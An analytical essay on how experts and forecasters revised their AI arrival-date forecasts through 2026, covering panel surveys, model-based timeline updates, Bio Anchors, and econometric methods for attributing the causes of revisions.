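Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the people it surveys. If company researchers expect AI sooner than academics do, their shrinking share of the sample pushes the average date later, and researchers as a whole may have moved their forecasts earlier by more than five years. In the opening example, the effect was the opposite, because laboratory staff were a growing share of the sample.

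In the same survey, the median chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power doubled from 5% to 10%, which overstates how much the answers changed. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%.

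In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about artificial general intelligence, and the median expert's date was 2050. The earlier survey's date was 2042, but the difference is almost no evidence of whether anyone changed their mind, because the questions and the respondents were different. The panel's question covered only occupations that are mainly non-physical, which should be easier to automate than every task. It also asked for a date on the assumption that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the 50% date would be later still, perhaps around 2057. The panel also includes many economists and policy researchers.

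### Asking the same people twice

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) was designed to record when people change their minds. It began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of forecasting world events) and 1,400 members of the public, and surveys them every month. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered that August and September were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

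In summer 2025, the Institute asked panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists divided 100% among the levels, and the Institute calculated each person's expected level. It repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. These are the averages for people who answered both times:

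| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice moved up one level, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century."

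The same people answered the same question, so neither composition nor wording can explain these changes. A panel also shows individual movements that cancel out in the average. Here, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Two surveys of different people would have shown a small rise in the average, which could have meant either that everyone had moved up slightly or that two large groups had moved in opposite directions.

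Panels are more precise as well. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other half. With so much disagreement, two fresh samples will differ by luck. If forecasts vary between people with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between a person's first and second answers is ρ, the standard error of the change with *n* panelists is:

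σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / *n*)

With fresh samples, ρ is zero. For 200 people and a σ of 1 level, the standard error is 0.10 with fresh samples and 0.045 with a panel whose ρ is 0.8. A rise of 0.20 would be two standard errors with fresh samples and more than four with the panel.

The drawback of surveying the same panel twice is that some members miss a wave. Only 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves, so at least a quarter of the original panel did not. If a quarter of the experts are missing and didn't revise their forecasts at all, the true average rise is 0.15 instead of 0.20. For the true rise to be zero, the missing experts would have to have lowered their forecasts by an average of 0.6, three times as much as the others raised theirs. The forecasts therefore probably did rise, but the size of the rise is less certain.

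Monthly surveys may also change the people who take them. Panelists think about AI more than they otherwise would, and can read the other groups' published forecasts. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 between the two waves. Both groups may have responded to the same events, or the superforecasters may have deferred to the experts.

A panel is also the wrong tool for some questions. It follows the people who counted as experts in 2025 and misses anyone who entered the field later. If AI companies hire thousands of new researchers who expect rapid progress, opinion in the field shifts even if nobody changes their mind. A fresh sample would pick this up, and the composition effect would then be part of the answer rather than an error to remove.

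### Do missed forecasts cause long-term revisions?

An obvious explanation for the upward revisions is that AI kept beating short-term forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed how accurately 421 forecasters had predicted 2025 in a survey that the website AI Digest ran about a year earlier. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
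|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters had little reason to revise their view of benchmark progress, since they were close on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. Revenue surprised them most, partly because the survey understated the starting point. It gave revenue at the time as $4.7 billion, using an old figure for OpenAI, when the true number at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters multiplied the number they were given by the growth they expected, the outdated figure accounts for about half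 of their error on a logarithmic scale, and only the other half is evidence that revenue grew faster than they expected.

Forecasters who expected machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so the year's results gave neither group much reason to adopt the other's long-term view. As Epoch AI explains, people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

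Forecasts made in 2025 did much worse. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts from several groups in October, including the LEAP panel. Todd, who had joined the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, also above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. In the spring 2026 survey wave, the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had measured Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

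Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd reports that they were right.

If misses like these caused the long-term revisions, the groups with the largest misses should have revised most. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters did revise about twice as much as experts, but the public barely revised, even though it had missed by at least as much as the experts. Perhaps people revise after a miss only if they learn of it, and most members of the public never learned how their forecasts had turned out. Three groups are too few to tell whether the misses caused the revisions.

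LEAP's data would allow a better test, because the same people made short-term and long-term forecasts in 2025. Researchers could check whether the panelists whose short-term forecasts were furthest off later revised their long-term forecasts the most. They would have to allow for carelessness, since someone who put low numbers on everything in 2025 would have large errors and would probably give higher numbers the next time even without any news.

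Mathematics may soon offer a clearer example. According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The LEAP panel had last answered the question about AI's effect on society four months earlier. If its members raise their forecasts next time, the solution will be a plausible reason, though by then they will also have seen new models and METR's report on Anthropic.

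### Can people say why they changed their minds?

The simplest way to learn why people revised their forecasts is to ask them. LEAP panelists explain their answers in writing, and Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of these explanations to describe the arguments behind fast and slow forecasts. These arguments help explain why forecasts differ between people, but they are weaker evidence about why someone's forecast changed, because many of them were just as available the year before. For example, if a panelist cites the steady growth of computing power in two survey waves, that argument doesn't explain why their forecast changed between them.

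Few people give reasons when they don't have to. Although there were 421 forecasters, only 33 of the explanations that Epoch AI examined were about revenue. Epoch AI wanted to know whether people had misread "annualized revenue" as revenue for the whole year. Nine explanations clearly showed that the forecaster had understood the term, two clearly showed that the forecaster had not, and the other 22 were too vague to tell.

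Todd gives an unusually specific account of his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new. He also underestimated how quickly a test score can rise from a low starting point. Both explanations are believable, and he reports that his forecasts improved once he had corrected these errors. But he identified them after seeing the results, when an explanation that fits is easy to find. Forecasters who build explicit models of AI progress can explain their forecasts' changes better, because they can change one input and rerun the model.

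People also find it hard to judge what would have happened otherwise. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. On average, they thought progress would have slowed most with a smaller fall in the cost of computing, and least with less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms. But many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question. In METR's first productivity trial, developers could not tell whether AI had sped up their own work. A panelist who attributes a revised forecast to one impressive model may be no better at judging whether they would have revised it without that model.

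LEAP could run an experiment instead of relying on panelists' stated reasons. Before it next repeats the question about 2040, it could show a randomly chosen half of the panelists how their short-term forecasts had turned out. If that half then revised their 2040 forecasts more than the other half, the difference would measure the effect of learning about their misses. Economists who study market reactions can measure revisions within hours of the news, but only for all traders combined.

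## How do forecasters account for their own revisions?

Unlike LEAP's panelists, forecasters who calculate their dates from an explicit model can change one input back to its old value and see what they would have predicted without a piece of news.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, has published a formula simple enough to show the method. It predicts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* bases the prediction on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. If uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, the wait in months is:

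d × log<sub>2</sub>((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that would indicate an automated coder, and d is the doubling time in months. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5, which puts an automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028. The table shows results for other values. Those for u and d come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the one for U comes from the project's full model. The last row is invented.

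| Change | Kind of change | Wait in months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.2 | – |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | Data | 14.9 | −6.4 |
| Present uplift of 4 | Data | 13.3 | −7.9 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 and uplift of 4 | Data | 9.3 | −11.9 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | Judgment | 24.8 | +3.5 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Structure | 18.0 | −3.2 |

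The cause of a revision matters to anyone deciding whether to make the same one. New measurements give other people a reason to revise too, but a corrected mistake in one group's equations affects only those who relied on them.

As with compute and algorithms, the credit for each change depends on the order in which the forecaster makes them. The two survey figures save a total of 14.3 months when changed separately but only 11.9 when changed together, because a higher starting uplift leaves fewer doublings to speed up. The shorter doubling time therefore saves 6.4 months if the forecaster introduces it first and 4.0 if they introduce it second.

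### The five-year delay of December 2025

In April 2025, the project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It replaced the underlying model that December. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares the old and new dates for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than an automated coder. With every parameter at its median value, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project divided the five years as follows:

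| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Revised parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | about 1 year |

The project traces only 0.6 years of the revision directly to new test results, which showed that time horizons at 80% reliability had risen more slowly than expected. Much of the rest came from correcting the model. The old version had implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. The forecasters wrote that better modeling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

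The size of the delay also depends on which version of the old model is the baseline. A version in which the time horizon grew at a constant rate gave September 2028, which would make the delay about three and a quarter years.

Newspapers reported the change as an expert postponing the end of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project objects that several of them compared the wrong numbers. They compared 2027, the most likely single year in the old forecast, with a median from the new one. A median is usually later than the most likely year when very long delays are possible, so this comparison overstates how much the forecast changed. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task was already 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

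By January 2026, those medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. The forecasters adjust the model's output by judgment, so the table of delays, which describes only that output, does not explain these movements. In April 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he distrusted it enough to expect one in 2030. His forecast therefore already included part of the correction when the corrected model gave a later date.

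### The April and August revisions

The forecasts soon moved back. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They listed four reasons:

1. They switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1.
2. They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
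3. They shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland).
4. Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The last two reasons include how far an input moved, but none of the four includes how many months it took off the forecast. The reasons also overlap, since the new test and the new models were among the grounds for the shorter doubling time. And the switch to the new test was not evidence of faster progress, because METR's revision had made the trend steeper for the same models.

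A rough calculation can fill in how much each of Kokotajlo's two inputs contributed to his revision. Suppose the best model's time horizon was one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. A three-year horizon was then 12.6 doublings away, and a one-year horizon was 11.0 away. The shorter doubling time brings the forecast forward by 19 months if counted first and 16 if counted second, while lowering the required horizon from three years to one brings it forward by 9 or 6. The total is 25 months, but Kokotajlo's actual revision was about a year and a half, partly because later doublings take less time in the project's model. Even so, the doubling time probably mattered two or three times as much as the requirement.

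Lifland's revision is a partial check, because the changes he listed did not include a lower requirement. His date also moved about a year and a half earlier, but it was further away to begin with. As a share of the time remaining as of April, Kokotajlo's wait fell by roughly 40% and Lifland's by roughly 30%.

The August update changed the evidence behind the forecasts more than the dates. The forecasters had worried that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, so they added two other ways to estimate how capable it must be, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for Halstead, who was publishing a forecast for the first time. Kokotajlo quantified one reason for his revision, taking one month off his forecast because events seemed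 to be moving at about 75% of the speed in AI 2027.

The forecasters also agreed on whether their dates should allow for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Their documentation had implied that the dates did, though some forecasters had been assuming the opposite. From August, all the dates assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who had previously allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date, even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

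Kokotajlo became more confident because uplift, revenue and time horizons gave almost the same date. That agreement deserves less weight than agreement among three separate studies would, because he chose the parameters for all three methods and ran them through the same model of AI research. The update acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift formula's result before he set his uplift parameters.

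### A surprise the model had given under 4%

Less than three months later, the forecasters concluded that the model had been wrong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could replace all of a company's human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single source of the change, but that ranking doesn't show how many months of the change came from the report.

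The forecasters calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

They then conditioned the model on the surprising observation. The model simulates many possible futures, each with its own values for the uncertain parameters, and conditioning means keeping only the simulations that match an observation. With Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4% of simulations reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Among simulations that matched the observation, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

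A second observation moved that date later. The forecasters also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and those that passed both tests typically had slower growth than those that passed only the November test. A single reading of 1.7 fits both a gradual speed-up and a sudden recent one, but the May figure favors the gradual one.

Conditioning assumes that one of the simulations is roughly right, and a surprise this large is a reason to doubt that. Suppose the forecasters had been 70% sure of the model, which gave the observation a 3% chance, and had put the other 30% on a different account of AI research that gave it a 30% chance. The joint probability with the observation is 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021 for the model and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the alternative. After the observation, the model therefore has only a 0.021 / 0.111 ≈ 19% chance of being right, and the February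 date applies only if it is.

If the model is wrong, the superhuman researcher could be nearer or further away. Imperfect AI may help researchers more than the model assumed, so that a speed-up of 1.7 can come from systems still far from replacing them. Or AI may have become good at research sooner than the model assumed. Most of the matching simulations fit the second explanation. In the median one, AI had already equaled a median human researcher in September at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the project calls research taste.

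That claim is testable, and a little evidence supports it. The August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's failure but could not settle on one.

The observed speed-up of 1.7 may also be wrong, since METR's own range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3. Suppose the model expected a speed-up of 1.2, give or take 0.25, and the observation has a typical error of 0.35. Weighting each by its precision gives a best estimate of about 1.4. Conditioning on exactly 1.7 leaves out this adjustment. The adjustment should be smaller for someone who has already lost confidence in the model, because the 1.2 came from it.

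Besides conditioning, the forecasters extrapolated three trends. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their speed-up gave mid 2028. The first calculation is a simplified version of the failed model, so it may share the model's mistakes. The other two are a better check on the February date because they extend trends in Anthropic's own figures. Both give later dates, but they depend on those figures being right.

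### Which input made Bio Anchors late?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report used the human brain to estimate how much effective compute a transformative AI would need, projected how fast effective compute would grow, and put its arrival around 2050. Few forecasters in the field still expect transformative AI to take that long.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes Cotra's underestimate of effective compute growth mainly to one input, algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Overall, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 77% of that gap.

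A simplified version of the calculation supports the claim that correcting this one input nearly corrects the date. This version assumes constant growth from a starting point 12 powers of ten below the required effective compute.

| Growth figures corrected | Yearly growth | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Compute only | 4.6× | 18.0 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Both | 10.7× | 11.7 |

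The error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had two sources. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew 68% a year. She then lowered that figure out of caution, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. About 31% of the error, again on a logarithmic scale, came from her caution, and the rest came from a measurement that was too low for frontier AI. Cotra had said at the time that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least.

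Correcting the growth figures is not enough in a fuller model, however. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, updated a successor to Bio Anchors by the researcher Tom Davidson, which had predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Crox made two changes and reported the result of each:

- With Epoch AI's growth figures alone, the date became late 2034.
- With a new starting point alone, in which the AI of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, it became 2032.
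- With both, it became late 2028.

The growth figures therefore account for about five years of the change if Crox applies them first and about three if he applies them second. The new starting point accounts for eight years if applied first and about six if applied second. It matters more in either order, but it is also less certain, since Crox admits that the share of tasks is hard to ground in data. He then allowed for slower growth in spending and arrived at roughly 2030.

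Astral Codex Ten presents 2030 as the date the model gives with Epoch AI's numbers, and so attributes to measured growth an effect that came largely from Crox's judgment. Its explanation that one input was badly chosen is right about the growth rate but too simple about the date. Nobody yet knows how wrong Bio Anchors was, because the milestone hasn't arrived. Both accounts measure its error against later forecasts, which could be wrong themselves.

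### Explaining a swing without a model

Most people who revise a forecast have no model to rerun. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, tried to explain why forecasters as a group predicted earlier dates for artificial general intelligence in early 2025 and later dates by the end of the year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year.

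In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) attributes the early excitement to reasoning models and gives several reasons why it faded. Training on mathematics and code had not made models good at messier tasks such as booking a flight. More than two thirds of the improvement seemed to come from letting models think for longer, which companies could not afford to keep increasing at the same rate. Reinforcement learning used enormous amounts of compute relative to how much the models learned from it. AI was also less useful at work than its demonstrations suggested.

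These reasons are plausible, but Wiblin quantifies only one. AI 2027 had overlooked that improvements get harder to find, and he says correcting this moved its dates back by one to two years. Disappointing benchmark scores don't explain the revisions well, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most results for the year were close to the median forecast. Wiblin said he wasn't very confident in his explanation, because companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

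Wiblin had recorded it on January 29, 2026, when opinion was already swinging back. In July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he called it perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published and partly withdrew the point about thinking time. A Redwood Research analysis had found that AI's cost stayed at about 3% of a human's as tasks got longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people gave them bigger tasks.

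This finding weakens the argument for later dates, but it doesn't show that Wiblin was wrong about why people revised, because a false belief can change a forecast as much as a true one. Testing his explanation would require knowing which forecasters held the belief about thinking time in 2025, and whether they moved their dates further than those who did not.

Wiblin's second account lists five developments that made him expect AGI sooner, including useful coding agents and fast-growing revenue, and one that made him expect it later. He puts the net effect at about one year sooner but doesn't say how much each development contributed. He also says the list depends on what a person already expected. For example, the time horizon kept doubling every four months, but this didn't change his forecast because he had already assumed it would.

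### How far can readers trust a stated reason?

Some forecasters admit that they don't know why they changed their minds. In the history that the AI Futures Project published, Lifland's median moves from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and he comments, "I forget exactly why I updated." He has also forgotten most of the reason for another three-year move in mid 2024, though he thinks it was partly because he was spending time around people who expected AI sooner. In early 2025, Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028. He attributed the change to an argument by Lifland and a colleague, but added that he probably found it convincing because other events had already shaped his intuitions.

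Forecasters can avoid inventing reasons afterwards by saying in advance what would change their forecasts. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect AI sooner if benchmark trends kept their pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. The April update cited the time-horizon trend and Anthropic's tenfold yearly revenue growth, so he can't have picked those reasons to fit the result. But he hadn't said how many months each would move his forecast, so he could still choose the size of the revision.

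The same December note shows that a revision can come later than the evidence behind it. Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates, and said he expected his next update to go in that direction. His April revision may therefore have been based partly on information he already had in December.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes a similar complaint about the revisions that followed METR's report, arguing that many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Six weeks before the report, as thezvi notes elsewhere, Anthropic had already published a speed-up of at least 1.5, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The problem of order arises again here, because a forecaster who had fully believed Anthropic's figure would have revised then and had a smaller revision to credit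 to METR. But someone who distrusts a company's claims about itself has good reason to wait for an outside investigator, and can fairly credit METR.

Many forecasters revised in the same direction in November, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because they were mostly responding to the same document. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls METR's report the most influential new evidence and describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world. They also borrow from one another. In August 2025, Greenblatt published Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and Kokotajlo recommended it when he moved his median to the end of 2029. A year later, Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months for coding uplift instead of the 3.5 that Anthropic's surveys implied, partly in deference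 to Lifland and Greenblatt. In the simple formula, that choice delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by six months.

If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as precise as that of this many independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 1.2. Nine extra people who have read the same report add almost nothing.

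Forecasters who rely on the same evidence can also all be misled by it. Many of these forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizons, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these greatly overstate the tasks AI can handle in real work. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of tasks AI completed at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted. If he is right, the April revision loses much of its support, because most of the reasons given for it concerned time horizons. The November revision depends more on what METR saw inside Anthropic, a company on which Naam has little data.

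## Can shock models and event studies separate the causes?

Economists faced these problems long before AI. Output, prices and interest rates also have many causes that act at once, and people often can't say why they changed course. Macroeconomists split the history of a series into the effects of past shocks, meaning movements in a driver that nobody could have predicted from what came before. Financial economists measure how prices move around a single piece of news.

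### Splitting a series into past shocks

The standard tool in macroeconomics is the structural vector autoregression. Suppose an analyst has quarterly figures for the growth of training compute and for the gain in a capability index. The first step is to forecast both series from their recent past:

x<sub>t</sub> = k + B·x<sub>t−1</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

- x<sub>t</sub> is the pair of values in quarter t.
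- k and B are constants that the analyst estimates from the data.
- e<sub>t</sub> is the pair of forecast errors, the part of each value that the past did not predict.

This is the reduced form. It can forecast, but it can't explain, because the two errors usually move together. If a company's compute and its index both grow more than expected in the same quarter, the extra compute may have raised the index, or an algorithmic breakthrough may have raised the index and persuaded the company to use more compute. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains, each error then mixes several underlying disturbances. The second step is to separate them:

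e<sub>t</sub> = S·u<sub>t</sub>

Here u<sub>t</sub> contains the shocks, which are uncorrelated with one another and have a standard deviation of 1. S is a table of how strongly each shock moves each series in the quarter when it strikes. With S and B, the analyst can work out Θ<sub>ℓ</sub>, the effect of a shock on the index ℓ quarters later. The historical decomposition, in the form that *Instrumental Variable Identification of Dynamic Variance Decompositions* (2020) gives, adds up these effects for one kind of shock:

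contribution in quarter t = Θ<sub>0</sub>·u<sub>t</sub> + Θ<sub>1</sub>·u<sub>t−1</sub> + Θ<sub>2</sub>·u<sub>t−2</sub> + …

For example, suppose a compute shock of size 1 adds 0.6 points to the index's gain immediately, 0.3 a quarter later, 0.15 the quarter after that and nothing thereafter. If the last three compute shocks were 1, 0 and 2, from oldest to newest, compute contributed 0.15 + 0 + 1.2 = 1.35 points to the latest gain. A variance decomposition, by contrast, gives a shock's average importance over the whole period. *Structural Analysis of Vector Autoregressive Models* (2023) recommends historical decomposition for explaining a particular episode, such as one company's acceleration.

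The decomposition covers only departures from the forecast. If compute quadruples every year, as everyone expects, the compute shocks are all zero and the progress from compute is part of the baseline. The decomposition would then attribute none of the progress to compute, even if compute caused most of it. A shock model is therefore better suited to explaining an acceleration than a long, steady rise.

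### Why the data leave the shocks undetermined

Suppose the two forecast errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them is 0.6, and both series came in 1 above forecast in the latest quarter. The table shows three possible versions of S, where u<sub>1</sub> is the compute shock and u<sub>2</sub> is the algorithm shock.

| Version | Error in compute | Error in the index | Compute's share of the index error |
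|---|---|---|---|
| A | u<sub>1</sub> | 0.6u<sub>1</sub> + 0.8u<sub>2</sub> | 60% |
| B | 0.95u<sub>1</sub> + 0.32u<sub>2</sub> | 0.32u<sub>1</sub> + 0.95u<sub>2</sub> | 25% |
| C | 0.8u<sub>1</sub> + 0.6u<sub>2</sub> | u<sub>2</sub> | 0% |

In version A, the compute shock must have been 1, which explains 0.6 of the index error. In version C, compute shocks don't reach the index within the quarter, so the algorithm shock explains the whole error.

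All three versions imply the same standard deviations and the same correlation, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, more data on the two series would never favor one version over another. S has four unknown numbers, but the errors provide only three facts (two standard deviations and a correlation). Adding investment as a third series gives nine unknowns and six facts. Because infinitely many versions of S always fit, as *Principled Identification of Structural Dynamic Models* (2025) notes, choosing one requires an outside assumption. *A Millennium of UK Business Cycles* (2025) describes these versions as rotations of a single starting solution.

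### What the usual remedies would assume about AI

The oldest remedy is a causal ordering, in which some shocks can't affect some series until the next quarter. Version A puts compute first, so it assumes that an algorithmic breakthrough can't change training compute within the quarter. That is plausible for new data centers, which take longer than a quarter to build, but a company can move existing chips from serving customers to training within days. Version C puts the index first, so it assumes that extra compute takes at least a quarter to improve a model. Investment would probably come last, because investors can react to a new model the day it is released, but their money takes much longer to become working chips.

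Analysts who doubt such strict timing assumptions can restrict only the direction of each effect. *Sharpening Identification in Large Structural VARs Using Narrative Restrictions* (2025) uses the signs of effects to distinguish ten kinds of shock. For instance, an investment shock raises both output and prices, while a technology shock raises output but lowers prices. Chip prices could similarly help separate causes in AI, because a better supply of chips should lower them and an investment boom should raise them.

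The right sign for an algorithm shock is harder to choose. Better algorithms might attract money and so raise compute, or they might let a developer use less of it. In the example, if each shock raises both series and moves its own series most, compute's share of the index error lies between 0% and 60%. If an algorithm shock lowers compute instead, the share lies between 60% and 106%. It can exceed 100% because a bad algorithm shock may have offset part of compute's contribution. Both ranges come from the same data, yet they meet only at about 60%.

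The third remedy is an outside instrument, an event that moves one driver for reasons unrelated to the others. According to *Algorithm-Driven SVARs* (2026), the instrument must be correlated with the shock of interest and uncorrelated with every other shock. Suppose fires at chip factories lower compute growth by 3 units on average and the index's gain by 1 unit in the same quarter. A compute shock then moves the index a third as much as it moves compute. Only version B has that ratio, so compute's share is 25%.

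Unlike an accounting split, an estimate based on an instrument would include in compute's effect any better algorithms that the extra compute made possible. But good instruments are scarce. Export controls on chips, an obvious candidate, break the second condition because governments tighten them partly in response to advances in AI. The accidental leak of a rival's method might serve for algorithms, and a rise in interest rates unrelated to AI for investment, but each would have to happen several times to be of much use.

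Economists also use a method called max-share, which the Richmond Fed describes in a discussion of news about productivity. It picks the shock that explains the most movement in a series over a chosen period. Researchers could use it to find the most important shock to a capability index, but they could not tell from the result whether that shock was compute, algorithms or a mixture of both.

### The nearest applications

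No published study appears to have used a structural vector autoregression to explain an AI capability index, a count of AI incidents or a forecast about AI. The closest studies examine how AI affects the economy, so they treat AI as the cause rather than the outcome.

Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025), in *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, used British patent filings from 1982 to 2022. Their instrument was the growth in AI patents not predicted by earlier filings or the Bank of England's economic forecasts. A positive shock raised productivity at once, by up to about 0.15%, and lowered unemployment. Natoli, in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Innovation*, found a similar expansion in the United States, along with more inequality. Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, built an index of AI uncertainty from newspaper articles and found that greater uncertainty lowers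 share prices, hours worked and wages.

The British study shows that even the AI series is hard to measure. An automatic classifier labeled about 190,000 of 543,000 patents as AI. In a test on patents that people had sorted, it labeled 23% of the non-AI patents as AI and missed 15% of the actual AI patents. If those error rates hold for the full set, more than half of the 190,000 are not AI patents. The instrument may still work if the errors stay steady over time, but then the shocks are partly news about computing in general.

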